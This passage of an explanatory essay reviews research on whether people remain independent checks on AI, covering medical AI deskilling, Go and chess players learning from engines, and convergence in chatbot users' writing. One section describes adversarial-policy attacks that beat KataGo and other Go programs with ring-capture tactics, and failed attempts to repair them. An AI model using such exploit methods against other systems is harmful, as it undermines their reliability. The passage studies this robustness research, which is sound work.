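Trainees who had practised with the AI did best on every measure. The approximate φ between two of them was 0.12, compared with 0.23 for those who never had the AI and 0.24 for those who had it only in training. Practice with the AI therefore seems to have made people more accurate and less likely to fail together.

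A gain of ten points from 15 scans is surprisingly large: it is three times the gain from training in the first experiment. He and colleagues suggest that practice worked because the trainees could always see the scan, had to make the final diagnosis themselves and could compare their reading with the AI's. Students in the mathematics experiment mentioned in the first section could instead get complete solutions from a chatbot, which may explain why they later did worse without it. But the trainees took the unaided test right after practising, so nobody knows how much they would have remembered a month later.

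The less detailed training also helped. He and colleagues take this as evidence that trainees built their own understanding from examples instead of copying a list of features from the AI. That is plausible, but people can also learn a machine's mistakes from examples, as the medical students in the previous section did from labels alone.

### Overruling the AI when it was wrong

How well these trainees could back up the AI depends on how they did on the scans it got wrong. In the first experiment, the AI got only five scans wrong. When they saw its advice on those scans, trainees who had not trained with it disagreed with its answer 66.7% of the time, and trainees who had trained with it disagreed 65.5% of the time. Each scan had only two possible answers, so trainees who disagreed with a wrong answer were right. In the second experiment, the group that had the AI for the first 15 scans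 disagreed with its wrong answers 75.6% of the time.

The wrong advice may have done harm even though these rates seem high. The medical students rejected the fictitious AI's wrong labels about as often, yet students who never had that AI almost always judged the same samples correctly. The published results for the lung scans don't show how often trainees without the AI were right on the same five scans. The advice did no harm there if they were right about two-thirds of the time, but a great deal if they were right 90% of the time. The results also don't show how the trainees handled the AI's mistakes once its help had stopped, so whether bias transmission occurred is unknown.

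Training with the AI helped people accept its correct answers. Trainees who had trained with it wrongly departed from 15.5% of those answers, compared with 22.8% for trainees who had not. From these rates, φ between the trainees' errors and the AI's was about 0.18 with the training and about 0.09 without it. φ was higher because the trained group made fewer mistakes where the AI was right, while catching almost the same share of the AI's errors. The increase did no harm here, because a rise in φ makes a person a worse backup only if she also catches fewer of the AI's errors.

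He and colleagues also offer evidence that training helped people spot the AI's mistakes. They rescored the AI's answers, counting them as "cancer" only when its stated probability was at least 95%, which raised the number of wrong answers from 5 to 13. On those 13, the trained group disagreed with the AI 81.2% of the time and the untrained group 70.5%. But under this rule, if the AI gives a real cancer an 80% probability, its answer counts as "harmless". A trainee who agrees that it is probably cancer then counts as having overruled the AI, so the result may only show that trained people followed the displayed probabilities more closely.

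### Colonoscopies in Poland before and after AI

Novices have little skill to lose, so these experiments cannot show what happens to experienced doctors. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, which are bowel growths that can become cancerous. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

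In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the video screen. As part of a trial, it was switched on or off at random from day to day. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 examinations done without it in the following three months. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the AI was introduced, to give the doctors time to get used to it. Detection without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points), and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, attracted wide attention as apparent evidence of deskilling, the loss of a skill through reliance on a machine.

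The results on the days with AI make this explanation less certain. Detection with AI was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before its introduction, although this difference was not statistically significant. This pattern could arise if the doctors had lost skill and the AI had partly made up for it, or if the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the first explanation and add that deskilling may have exaggerated the benefits of AI in earlier trials, because doctors in those trials may have done unusually badly on the days without it.

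The patients could well have differed, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study almost doubled, from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the busier schedule, rather than the AI, might have lowered detection by tiring the doctors or leaving them too little time. The study has no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have settled this. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits, which would presumably be easier to reverse.

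Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and also mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Detection fell by 8.4 and 12.1 points at the two centres that had started highest, while the published counts imply falls of about one and four points at the other two. Regression to the mean can explain why detection fell most at the best centres, but it would normally make the weakest centres improve, where detection also fell.

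The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the type most likely to become cancerous, before the AI (0.062 per examination) as afterwards (0.063). Advanced adenomas are too rare for this to rule out a decline in detection, but it suggests that the doctors were mainly finding fewer of the less dangerous growths.

### Later studies of colonoscopy

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, rather than adenoma detection, because Norway's national register records the polyp measure. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

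| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After adjusting for differences between doctors, the analysis found no significant change in either group from before the AI to after it. The experienced group's results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, which is evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one but does not rule out a smaller loss. The evidence from the less experienced group is weaker because three of its seven doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

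The two studies may not conflict. The Norwegian study counted only polyps that doctors estimated by eye to be at least 5 mm, so a loss confined to tiny adenomas would hardly affect its results. Also, the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after the AI is removed. Even then, it would matter for backups, because a doctor whose AI breaks down for an afternoon is in the same position as the Polish doctors, with no time to get used to working alone.

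In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a setting closer to the Polish one. A Japanese centre put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and the researchers compared 4,712 matched colonoscopies with and without it. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part. In the rooms without AI, doctors whose detection rates started at 25% or higher continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. This is evidence against a lasting decline, but doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that this could hide some deskilling.

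*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, raises a different worry, that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. It points out that doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. But the centre did not assign patients to rooms at random, and it seems unlikely that boxes on a screen would distract doctors enough to make them overlook half of all invasive cancers. An undetected difference between the patients may be a better explanation.

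AI may also help doctors in training. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that Polish trainees taught with AI later scored better on quality measures than those taught without it. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

This evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a recent review, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. Another recent review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the findings for colonoscopy inconsistent. In their reply to letters about their paper, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe it as hypothesis-generating and say that trials must now establish whether the effect is real. That seems right, since some short-term loss of skill is plausible but nobody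 has yet separated it from changes in the patients and the workload.

### Lost accuracy compared with lost independence

Even if the Polish doctors' loss of accuracy is real, a less accurate doctor is not necessarily a much worse check on the AI. The table applies the joint-failure formula from the first section to an AI that misses 5% of dangerous cases.

| Expert misses | φ | Both miss | Share of the AI's misses that the expert catches |
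|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 1.9% | 63% |
| 30% | 0.1 | 2.5% | 50% |
| 20% | 0.3 | 3.6% | 28% |
| 30% | 0.3 | 4.5% | 10% |

If the expert goes from missing 20% of dangerous cases to missing 30%, the number of cases that both she and the AI miss rises by about a third. If her accuracy stays the same but φ, the correlation between her misses and the AI's, rises from 0.1 to 0.3, these joint misses almost double. With φ still at 0.1, she would have to miss about half of all dangerous cases to produce the same increase. A rise in φ from 0.10 to only 0.17 adds as many joint misses as the ten-point loss of accuracy.

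Detection in the Polish figures fell by about a fifth. If the doctors had previously found adenomas in 80% of the patients who had them, they would now find them in about 63%. With φ at 0.1, joint misses with the AI in the table would rise from 1.9% to 2.9%. Even taken at face value, the Polish loss would do less harm than the increase in φ.

This comparison assumes that the AI is working and the expert is checking it. When the AI breaks down, φ doesn't matter, because patients depend on the expert's accuracy alone. An expert whose miss rate rises from 20% to 30% misses 50% more cases. In the expert reaction published by the Science Media Centre, Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire worries that a cyber-attack or a fault could take the AI away from doctors who have come to rely on it. A hospital that keeps doctors in reserve for breakdowns should worry most about lost accuracy,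 but one that uses them to catch the AI's errors should worry more about lost independence.

An expert's value as a backup also depends on which cases she starts to miss. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous growths, of which the AI misses 50 and the expert misses 200, including 19 of the AI's 50. If she starts to miss another 100, all of which the AI finds, the number missed by both stays at 19 and φ falls to about 0.04. She is less accurate on her own but still catches as many of the AI's misses as before. If the extra 100 instead include the 31 growths that the AI misses and she used to catch, she no longer catches any of the AI's misses.

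In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe something like the harmless case, which they call skill reallocation. A doctor who can rely on the AI to spot growths may practise spotting less and spend more effort on exposing the whole surface of the bowel, including its blind spots. The AI can only mark what the camera shows, so this effort would help doctors find some of the growths it would otherwise miss. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this shift safe as long as institutions preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading.

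In another letter printed with it, Levartovsky and Kopylov describe how the harmful case could arise. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on, and they suspect that doctors wait for the AI's markings instead of searching for polyps themselves. A doctor who does this will tend to miss whatever the AI misses. They are particularly concerned about sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer, because AI has improved detection of them less than detection of adenomas. The Polish study left these lesions out of its detection rate, so it could not show whether the doctors had become worse at finding them.

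Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate checks of doctors' performance with and without it. These checks would reveal lost accuracy, but a detection rate doesn't show whether doctors miss the same growths as the AI. A hospital could test this by collecting recordings of growths the AI failed to mark and showing them, without AI, to doctors who use it every day and to similar doctors who never have.

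## Chess and Go players: years of learning from stronger machines

The trainees in the last section took their unaided test right after practising with AI, and the Polish doctors had used AI for only a few months. Professional Go players have been learning from programs stronger than any human since about 2017, and chess players for longer. Go professionals are not allowed to use a program during official games, so the records of those games show, move by move, how well they play unaided.

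In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Until 2016 the best programs played at an amateur level. That March, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Professionals couldn't use AlphaGo, but in February 2017 a public program called Leela adopted a similar method, and others followed. For any position, these programs show several good moves, with the chance of winning after each and the likely continuation.

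### Better moves without help

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) scored the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional Go games from 2015 to 2019. They compared a player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the best move according to the program Leela Zero. Before Leela's release, players' moves were on average 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's. Afterwards the average gap was about 0.76 points smaller, and mistakes of ten points or more were about a third less common.

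Several details suggest that the programs caused the improvement. Players under 27 improved more than older ones, and their share of wins against older players rose from 53.1% to 58.5%. The 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program weaker than professionals, had no visible effect. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) also describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

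*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) goes much further back, covering 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. The researchers rated the moves with KataGo, a later and stronger program. Quality of play hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory.

In chess, by contrast, Bilalić and his co-authors examined 11.6 million decisions by elite players from 1985 to 2021 and found mostly steady improvement, with no clear jump when neural-network engines arrived in the late 2010s. One likely reason is that chess players had been able to learn from engines that rivalled the best humans since the late 1990s, whereas the programs available to Go players went from amateur level to superhuman within about a year.

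### Understanding or memory

To test whether Go players had simply memorised the programs' moves, Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining moves showed a similar improvement. This does not rule out memorisation, because the programs display several good moves and players could have memorised the second or third. But play also improved between moves 21 and 50. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game in the data contained, so players could hardly have memorised the answers.

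Players also became more adventurous. After AlphaGo, the first move that made a game's sequence of moves new tended to come earlier. Before AlphaGo, such moves were about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves in the same stage of the game, but afterwards they were only about 0.1 points worse. Some of these moves may have come from the players' private study with AI. Adding 600,000 computer-generated moves to the historical record hardly changed the result, but that is a small sample of what professionals could have seen in years of study.

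Another study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), links better human decisions to observing the AI's reasoning processes. This is encouraging for players' accuracy, but it doesn't show whether they remain independent of the programs. A player who has learned a program's way of evaluating positions can apply it to new positions, including those where it is wrong. The medical students who learned from a biased AI similarly extended its mistake to a new type of sample.

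### Openings became more alike

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a steep rise since 2017 in how often Go players' moves match those of a program similar to AlphaGo's successor. In the games from 2015 to 2019, players matched Leela Zero's first choice more often after its release, and the increase was about three percentage points larger among younger players than among older ones.

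Players also began to play more alike. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, studied corner patterns, the first eight alternating moves in one corner of the board. For about 15 years, the four most common patterns made up 8% to 13% of those played. After Leela's release, their share rose to as much as 37%. The chance that two games picked at random use the same pattern, a broader measure of concentration called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, rose from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 20.

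The effect was strongest among the best players. In 2021, ten opening patterns made up 66.8% of play among the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% among the bottom tenth. An organisation that picked its most skilled people as backups might therefore get those whose habits the machine had changed most. But this applies to the opening, which players can prepare at home. After 2017, they spent less time on these patterns and more on later stages, where preparation helps less.

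The rise in novelty and the loss of variety are compatible because novelty is measured against past games and concentration against other games of the same year. If all players abandon the old openings for the same few new ones, novelty and concentration will both rise.

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) seems to contradict this. Using 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024, Beheim finds that AI caused only a modest and short-lived disruption in openings. But he measures the first two moves of the game, which usually go to one of a few standard points near the corners. Players can keep these moves and still change what follows, so both results can be right. Beheim also links a recent decline in diversity to a shift from many small groups of players to a few large ones. This may have contributed to the convergence, but it does not easily explain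 why corner patterns became concentrated so suddenly after 2017.

Go players also shared sources of error before AI. In the 1990s, one reply in a popular opening had a respectable record of wins, but it vanished from professional play after Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the twentieth century, criticised it in 1996. If his criticism was wrong, professionals all made the same mistake by abandoning the move.

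### Why the game records cannot show shared mistakes

A player who comes to agree more with the AI becomes a worse backup only if she adopts its wrong moves. The studies of move quality cannot detect whether players do this, because they treat an AI's judgement as the right answer.

Suppose players are scored against a program's preferred moves, and those moves are the best ones in 97 of 100 positions. A player who copies the program every time gets a perfect score, while one who always finds the best move loses points on the three positions where the program is wrong. Since the program never errs by this measure, nobody can calculate φ, the correlation between its errors and a player's.

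Researchers could partly solve this by scoring the same games with a stronger, later program. They could then check whether players had adopted moves that the older program rated highly and the newer one rates poorly. This check would still miss any mistake that both programs make, and Go programs share at least one important mistake.

### A mistake that amateurs can see

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo set to a strength well above that of the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which can take over an hour even on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 36 of 50 games.

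The adversary is a bad Go player, and human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by getting it to surround some of the adversary's stones with a large ring-shaped group, and then capturing the whole group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. A person can see the danger much earlier and save the group.

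Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, learned the method from the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

People have since used the same trick against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other leading programs. A second program would therefore be a doubtful backup for KataGo in these positions, even though it is far stronger than any human in ordinary play. The weakness varies somewhat between programs, since the original adversary, without further training, won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

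This is a clear case of people who are much weaker overall being right where a machine is wrong. The image experiments had suggested that a person adds little, on average, to a much better machine, but the person may still be far better on a particular type of case. Such cases may be very rare until an opponent looks for them. KataGo appeared in 2019 and many professionals used it to analyse their games, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. People who could have recognised the mistake did not find it for years, probably because ordinary games seldom lead to such positions.

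### Attempts to repair the programs

The same team had earlier found a simpler weakness. When KataGo played without looking ahead, it could end the game too soon by passing its turn. A rule restricting passing stopped that attack completely, but the weakness involving rings has been much harder to fix.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. KataGo's developers had already begun the first, which was to start a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. The resulting program no longer lost to the original adversary. But a new version of the adversary, trained further, beat the strongest KataGo network of December 2023 in 65% of games. After the developers added more examples, another adversary still won 56% of games against a network from May 2024, which examined 65,536 positions per move. The researchers also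 found a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

For the second repair, Tseng's team put a program through nine rounds of attack and defence. By the end, it could usually beat every adversary it had trained against. A newly trained adversary then won with rings again, taking 81% of games against the program at a moderate level of search. Training that adversary took less than 5% as much computing power as training the program.

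In the third repair, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. Ring attacks beat that program too, so the convolutional design cannot be the whole cause of the weakness. The researchers suspect the training method, because these programs learn by playing against themselves, and an opponent with the same weakness will not exploit the resulting mistakes.

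The repairs made attacks harder, especially when the program had plenty of time to search, but they still failed against new rings that differed from the old ones in size, position and the stones inside them. These differences are slight to a person and make the ring no harder to defend, but the programs had to learn each variation almost separately. A person who understands why the ring is in danger is therefore a more dependable check than a program trained on thousands of examples. These tests end in May 2024, and later programs may do better.

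### Have players taken on the blind spot?

None of these studies measured whether professionals who train with AI have started to misjudge rings. The records of move quality could not show this, because KataGo and Leela Zero, which scored the moves, also misjudge rings.

There are reasons to doubt that it has spread. Players learn to judge whether a group is safe long before they study with a superhuman program, and they lose the stones when they get it wrong. This gives them immediate feedback that doesn't come from the AI, which the medical students lacked. If rings are as rare as they seem, professionals also received few wrong lessons about them. Pelrine and the others who copied the attack could still see what the programs missed.

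Players would pick up a program's mistakes about openings much more easily. If a program slightly overrates a corner pattern, no capture will expose the error, and the player may win or lose for some other reason a hundred moves later. A player who checks the pattern afterwards will probably use a similar program.

It would be easy to test directly how well players judge the rings. Wang and colleagues studied KataGo's network using pairs of positions that differ by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. Researchers could show such pairs, under time pressure, to professionals who train heavily with AI and to equally strong players who do not. If both groups judged the rings correctly, years of learning from AI would have left this particular check intact.

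### A person beside a chess engine

In chess, people have also worked with engines during games. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. By the early 2000s, according to Bilalić and colleagues, top players said they could no longer beat the best engines running on ordinary computers. But a person who loses to an engine may still correct some of its moves. In 2005, two amateurs using several computers won an online tournament that allowed any kind of help, ahead of teams that included grandmasters.

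That result is weak evidence that people and machines play best together, though it is often cited as proof. A single tournament involves few games, and this one did not compare each team with the same engines running alone for the same time. The amateurs may have gained as much from using several programs as from their own judgement of the moves.

Engines have become much better since then, and a person probably adds nothing to a modern one in ordinary play. The evidence is too poor to say in which year that became true. The study of elite players can't settle it, because it measures how well people chose moves themselves rather than how much they helped an engine. Settling it would have required matches between each new engine playing alone and the same engine with a human partner.

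A human partner can improve on such an engine only if she almost never overrules it wrongly. Suppose the engine makes two serious mistakes in 1,000 positions and she would correct one of them. If she also wrongly overrules it once, and that error does equal harm, she adds nothing overall. Even a grandmaster would find it hard to intervene so rarely.

The Go attacks suggest a narrower job for the person, who could leave ordinary moves to KataGo and intervene only when a large ring of its stones was in danger. She would rarely interfere with good play and could save games that KataGo would otherwise lose, but she would have to know about this weakness beforehand.

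## Chatbot users: do people come to write and reason alike?

Go professionals who studied with the same few programs began to play the same few openings. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots built on a handful of language models, and some researchers believe that these users' writing, speech and reasoning are converging too. This could make people less effective as backups to AI. Reviewers who think more like a model may overlook more of its mistakes, and a second reviewer who thinks more like the first may overlook the same ones.

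### Better stories that resemble each other

The best-known early evidence comes from *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), an experiment in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Writers who could ask for up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than those who worked alone, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning how suitable a story was for its audience and for publication. People who had done poorly on a creativity test gained the most, while the most creative gained almost nothing.

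Doshi and Hauser compared the stories using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that those with similar meanings get similar numbers. They scored how close each story was to the average of the others in its group, from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised this score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These changes are small, but the unaided stories spanned only about eight points. The stories also moved closer to the AI's ideas, so writers probably stayed near the starting point they were given. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using AI while readers get less variety.

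Later studies mostly agree. A meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer, reported in Lee's *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까* (2026), combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant loss of variety. Doshi, Hauser and their co-authors found the same pattern in caption contests and collaborative storytelling, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*. A replication in *Epitome* (2025) also found less variety when writers received five suggestions, but it had only 31 writers in three groups.

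How similar AI makes people's writing depends greatly on how they use it. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) call fears that creative work will become less varied "premature", because most experiments give people little reason to be original and let them use AI in only one way. In their own experiments, 200 people wrote stories and 400 wrote sales pitches for a camera, and half of them could chat freely with GPT-5 mini. The model's complete drafts were very similar, but people usually rewrote them, which restored much of the variety. Paying people for originality instead of technical quality restored more, though this effect was statistically significant only for the pitches. People who wrote without AI still produced the most varied work. Among people with access to the model, those with more AI experience relied more on its suggestions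 and wrote more alike.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a study of metaphors, found that variety fell when AI supplied the ideas but hardly fell when writers used AI only to refine and explain their own metaphors.

### After the chatbot is gone

The people in these studies still had the AI, so some of the similarity may come from text that the AI wrote. A backup has to judge without it. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested what similarity remains once people work without the AI. For seven days, 61 students listed creative uses for everyday objects and proposed new features for products. Thirty always worked without ChatGPT, and the other 31 had it, running GPT-4, only on days 2 to 6. On day 30, everyone listed uses for a sponge without help.

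While they had ChatGPT, the students produced more creative ideas than the control group, but this advantage had largely disappeared by day 7. The table shows how similar the listed uses were within each group, where 1 would mean that they all had the same meaning.

| Day | Students who always worked alone | Students who had ChatGPT on days 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 2 to 6 (average) | 0.37 | 0.51 |
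| 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The gap between the groups was about 0.13 while one of them had ChatGPT. It was roughly a quarter of that size on day 7 and nearly half on day 30.

A month is a long delay for this kind of experiment, but the result may not be reliable. A fading habit should have a smaller effect after a month than after a day. The students also worked with a different object each day, and the control group's similarity ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 across objects, so a single test with a sponge is weak evidence. A separate measure of how widely the ideas were spread showed no difference between the groups on day 7 but a clear one on day 30.

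Liu and colleagues report a very small p-value for day 30, but they compared many pairs of ideas from only 61 people and describe no correction for pairs that involve the same person. The day 30 test was a follow-up survey, and the paper doesn't report how much either group had used ChatGPT in the previous three weeks. Liu and colleagues write that the students went on giving "AI-like responses", but they measured how similar the students' ideas were to each other, not to ChatGPT's.

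Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test with a much shorter delay in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*. In their first experiment, 460 people listed uses for three objects in turn. For each object, some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, some saw seven strategies for finding ideas, and some had no help. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute before listing uses for a new object without help.

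In this last round, people who had seen strategies gave ideas that were less original than those of the control group, who had never had help. The strategy group's ideas were also more alike, both within each person's list and across the group. People who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ significantly from the control group in originality or in the variety within each person's list.

A likely explanation is that people can reuse a strategy on the next object, whereas an idea for using a tyre is little help with a shoe. The medical students who learned from a biased AI had similarly picked up a rule they could apply to new samples. If this explanation is right, advice on how to approach a problem could do more than answers to make people think alike. But in this experiment, the effect had to last only a minute to count as lasting. Oddly, neither kind of help made the groups' ideas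 more alike while it was on the screen, perhaps because people did not fully adopt the suggestions.

Other experiments have found that people do worse once AI help ends, but they could do worse without making the same mistakes as the AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a reading experiment with 168 people. Those who had used AI then solved 76% of the problems alone, compared with 89% for those who had not. The AI users also skipped more problems. Skipping a problem is different from giving the AI's wrong answer, but a reviewer who gives up will not catch the AI's mistake either.

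The effect may depend on what people ask for. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, studied 250 people who played problem-solving games. Those who asked the AI for solutions tended to do worse without it, and those who put their own thinking into words tended to do better. This is a correlation, and it may arise because weaker players ask for solutions more often.

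### Words people pick up

Speech shows lasting habits more clearly than writing, because people can't paste in a chatbot's words during an unscripted conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, which they have since extended. They estimated how common each word that ChatGPT favours would have been without ChatGPT, using the trends of words it does not favour.

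Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was 44% higher than expected. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, but the rise was statistically credible for only 13. "Delve" later fell to 15% below its expected level in the same podcasts, while "boast" and "meticulous" stayed common. By then, people had begun to treat "delve" as a sign of AI writing, and newer OpenAI models used it less. Speakers may therefore be able to drop a habit once they know where it came from.

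The same researchers also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. It used one of two names for each thing, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 noticed anything unusual about its vocabulary. People pick up words from human partners to a similar degree, but one chatbot can influence millions of people in the same direction.

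### From wording to reasoning

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, make the broadest case that people will come to think alike. Language models learn to predict the next word, which favours common phrases and views over rare ones, and training on human ratings can reduce variety further. People who use the models pick up some of these patterns and pass them on through their writing to other people and future models. Many models now set out their reasoning step by step, and Sourati and colleagues fear that people will see this as the only correct way to reason and neglect intuition and analogy. Sourati adds, in *AI chatbots are standardizing how people speak, write, and think* (The Brighter Side of News), that people who never use chatbots may feel pressure to conform to those who do.

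Some of the evidence goes beyond style. Sourati and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with a model designed to favour one side of an issue shifted towards that side in a survey afterwards. They also cite work by Agarwal and colleagues in which Indian participants who wrote with AI about topics such as food produced essays more like those of Americans.

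But most of Sourati and colleagues' evidence is about what models write, or what people write with a model's help. Their claim about styles of reasoning is mainly a prediction, and they say that the long-term studies needed to test it are lacking. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) describes a study of more than 880,000 texts. The study found that writing styles had become more alike without a change in overall meaning, so people can evidently adopt a model's style without adopting its opinions.

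The results of the creativity experiments may also not carry over fully to other work. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that the experiments cover only a few combinations of tasks, AI systems and users. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) says that at least one influential study used everyday tasks designed to measure individual creativity, not the variety of a group's ideas.

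### Agreement and shared errors

Even if people come to think more alike, they will not necessarily make the same mistakes. They may agree more because more of them are right. Suppose two people answer a set of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent at first. After using a chatbot for a year, they answer similar questions without it.

| | Each is right | They agree | Both are wrong | φ between their errors |
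|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 58% | 9% | 0 |
| After learning mostly correct things | 90% | 82% | 1% | 0 |
| After learning the same mistakes | 70% | 82% | 21% | 0.57 |

Agreement rises from 58% to 82% in both cases, but in one the pair almost never fails together, while in the other it fails together more than twice as often as before. Measuring only agreement wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

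Similar wording is even weaker evidence of shared errors. Two reviewers could write in the same chatbot prose while only one notices a wrong dose, or write quite differently and believe the same false date. Experiments that ask people for stories, metaphors or uses for a sponge can't measure shared errors, because those tasks have no right answers. Similarity between people also doesn't show that they have become more like the model.

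### A test of shared errors

A proper test would give heavy and light users of a widely used model a mix of questions that the model gets right and questions that it gets wrong. Researchers would establish the right answers without relying on the model, and participants would work without AI. If the model is right on 90% of the questions, the results might look like this.

| | Light users | Heavy users |
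|---|---|---|
| Right where the model is right | 60% | 70% |
| Right where the model is wrong | 60% | 50% |
| Right overall | 60% | 68% |
| φ with the model's errors | 0 | 0.13 |

In this made-up example, heavy users know more but are a worse check on the model. Researchers should also record which wrong answers people give. If heavy users choose the model's wrong answer unusually often, they are more likely to have learned it from the model.

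Heavy and light users may also differ in age, education or occupation. Researchers could get around this by comparing users of two chatbots on questions that only one of the models gets wrong. If each group tends to make its own model's mistakes, differences in ability or in the difficulty of the questions can't easily explain the result. Models share many errors, so finding enough such questions would take some work. Better still, they could randomly assign people to months of heavy or light use and test them before and after.

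The questions should come from the version of the model that people used. Someone who learned a mistake from an old model may keep making it after the developer has fixed it, but she would no longer share that mistake with the newer model she is checking.

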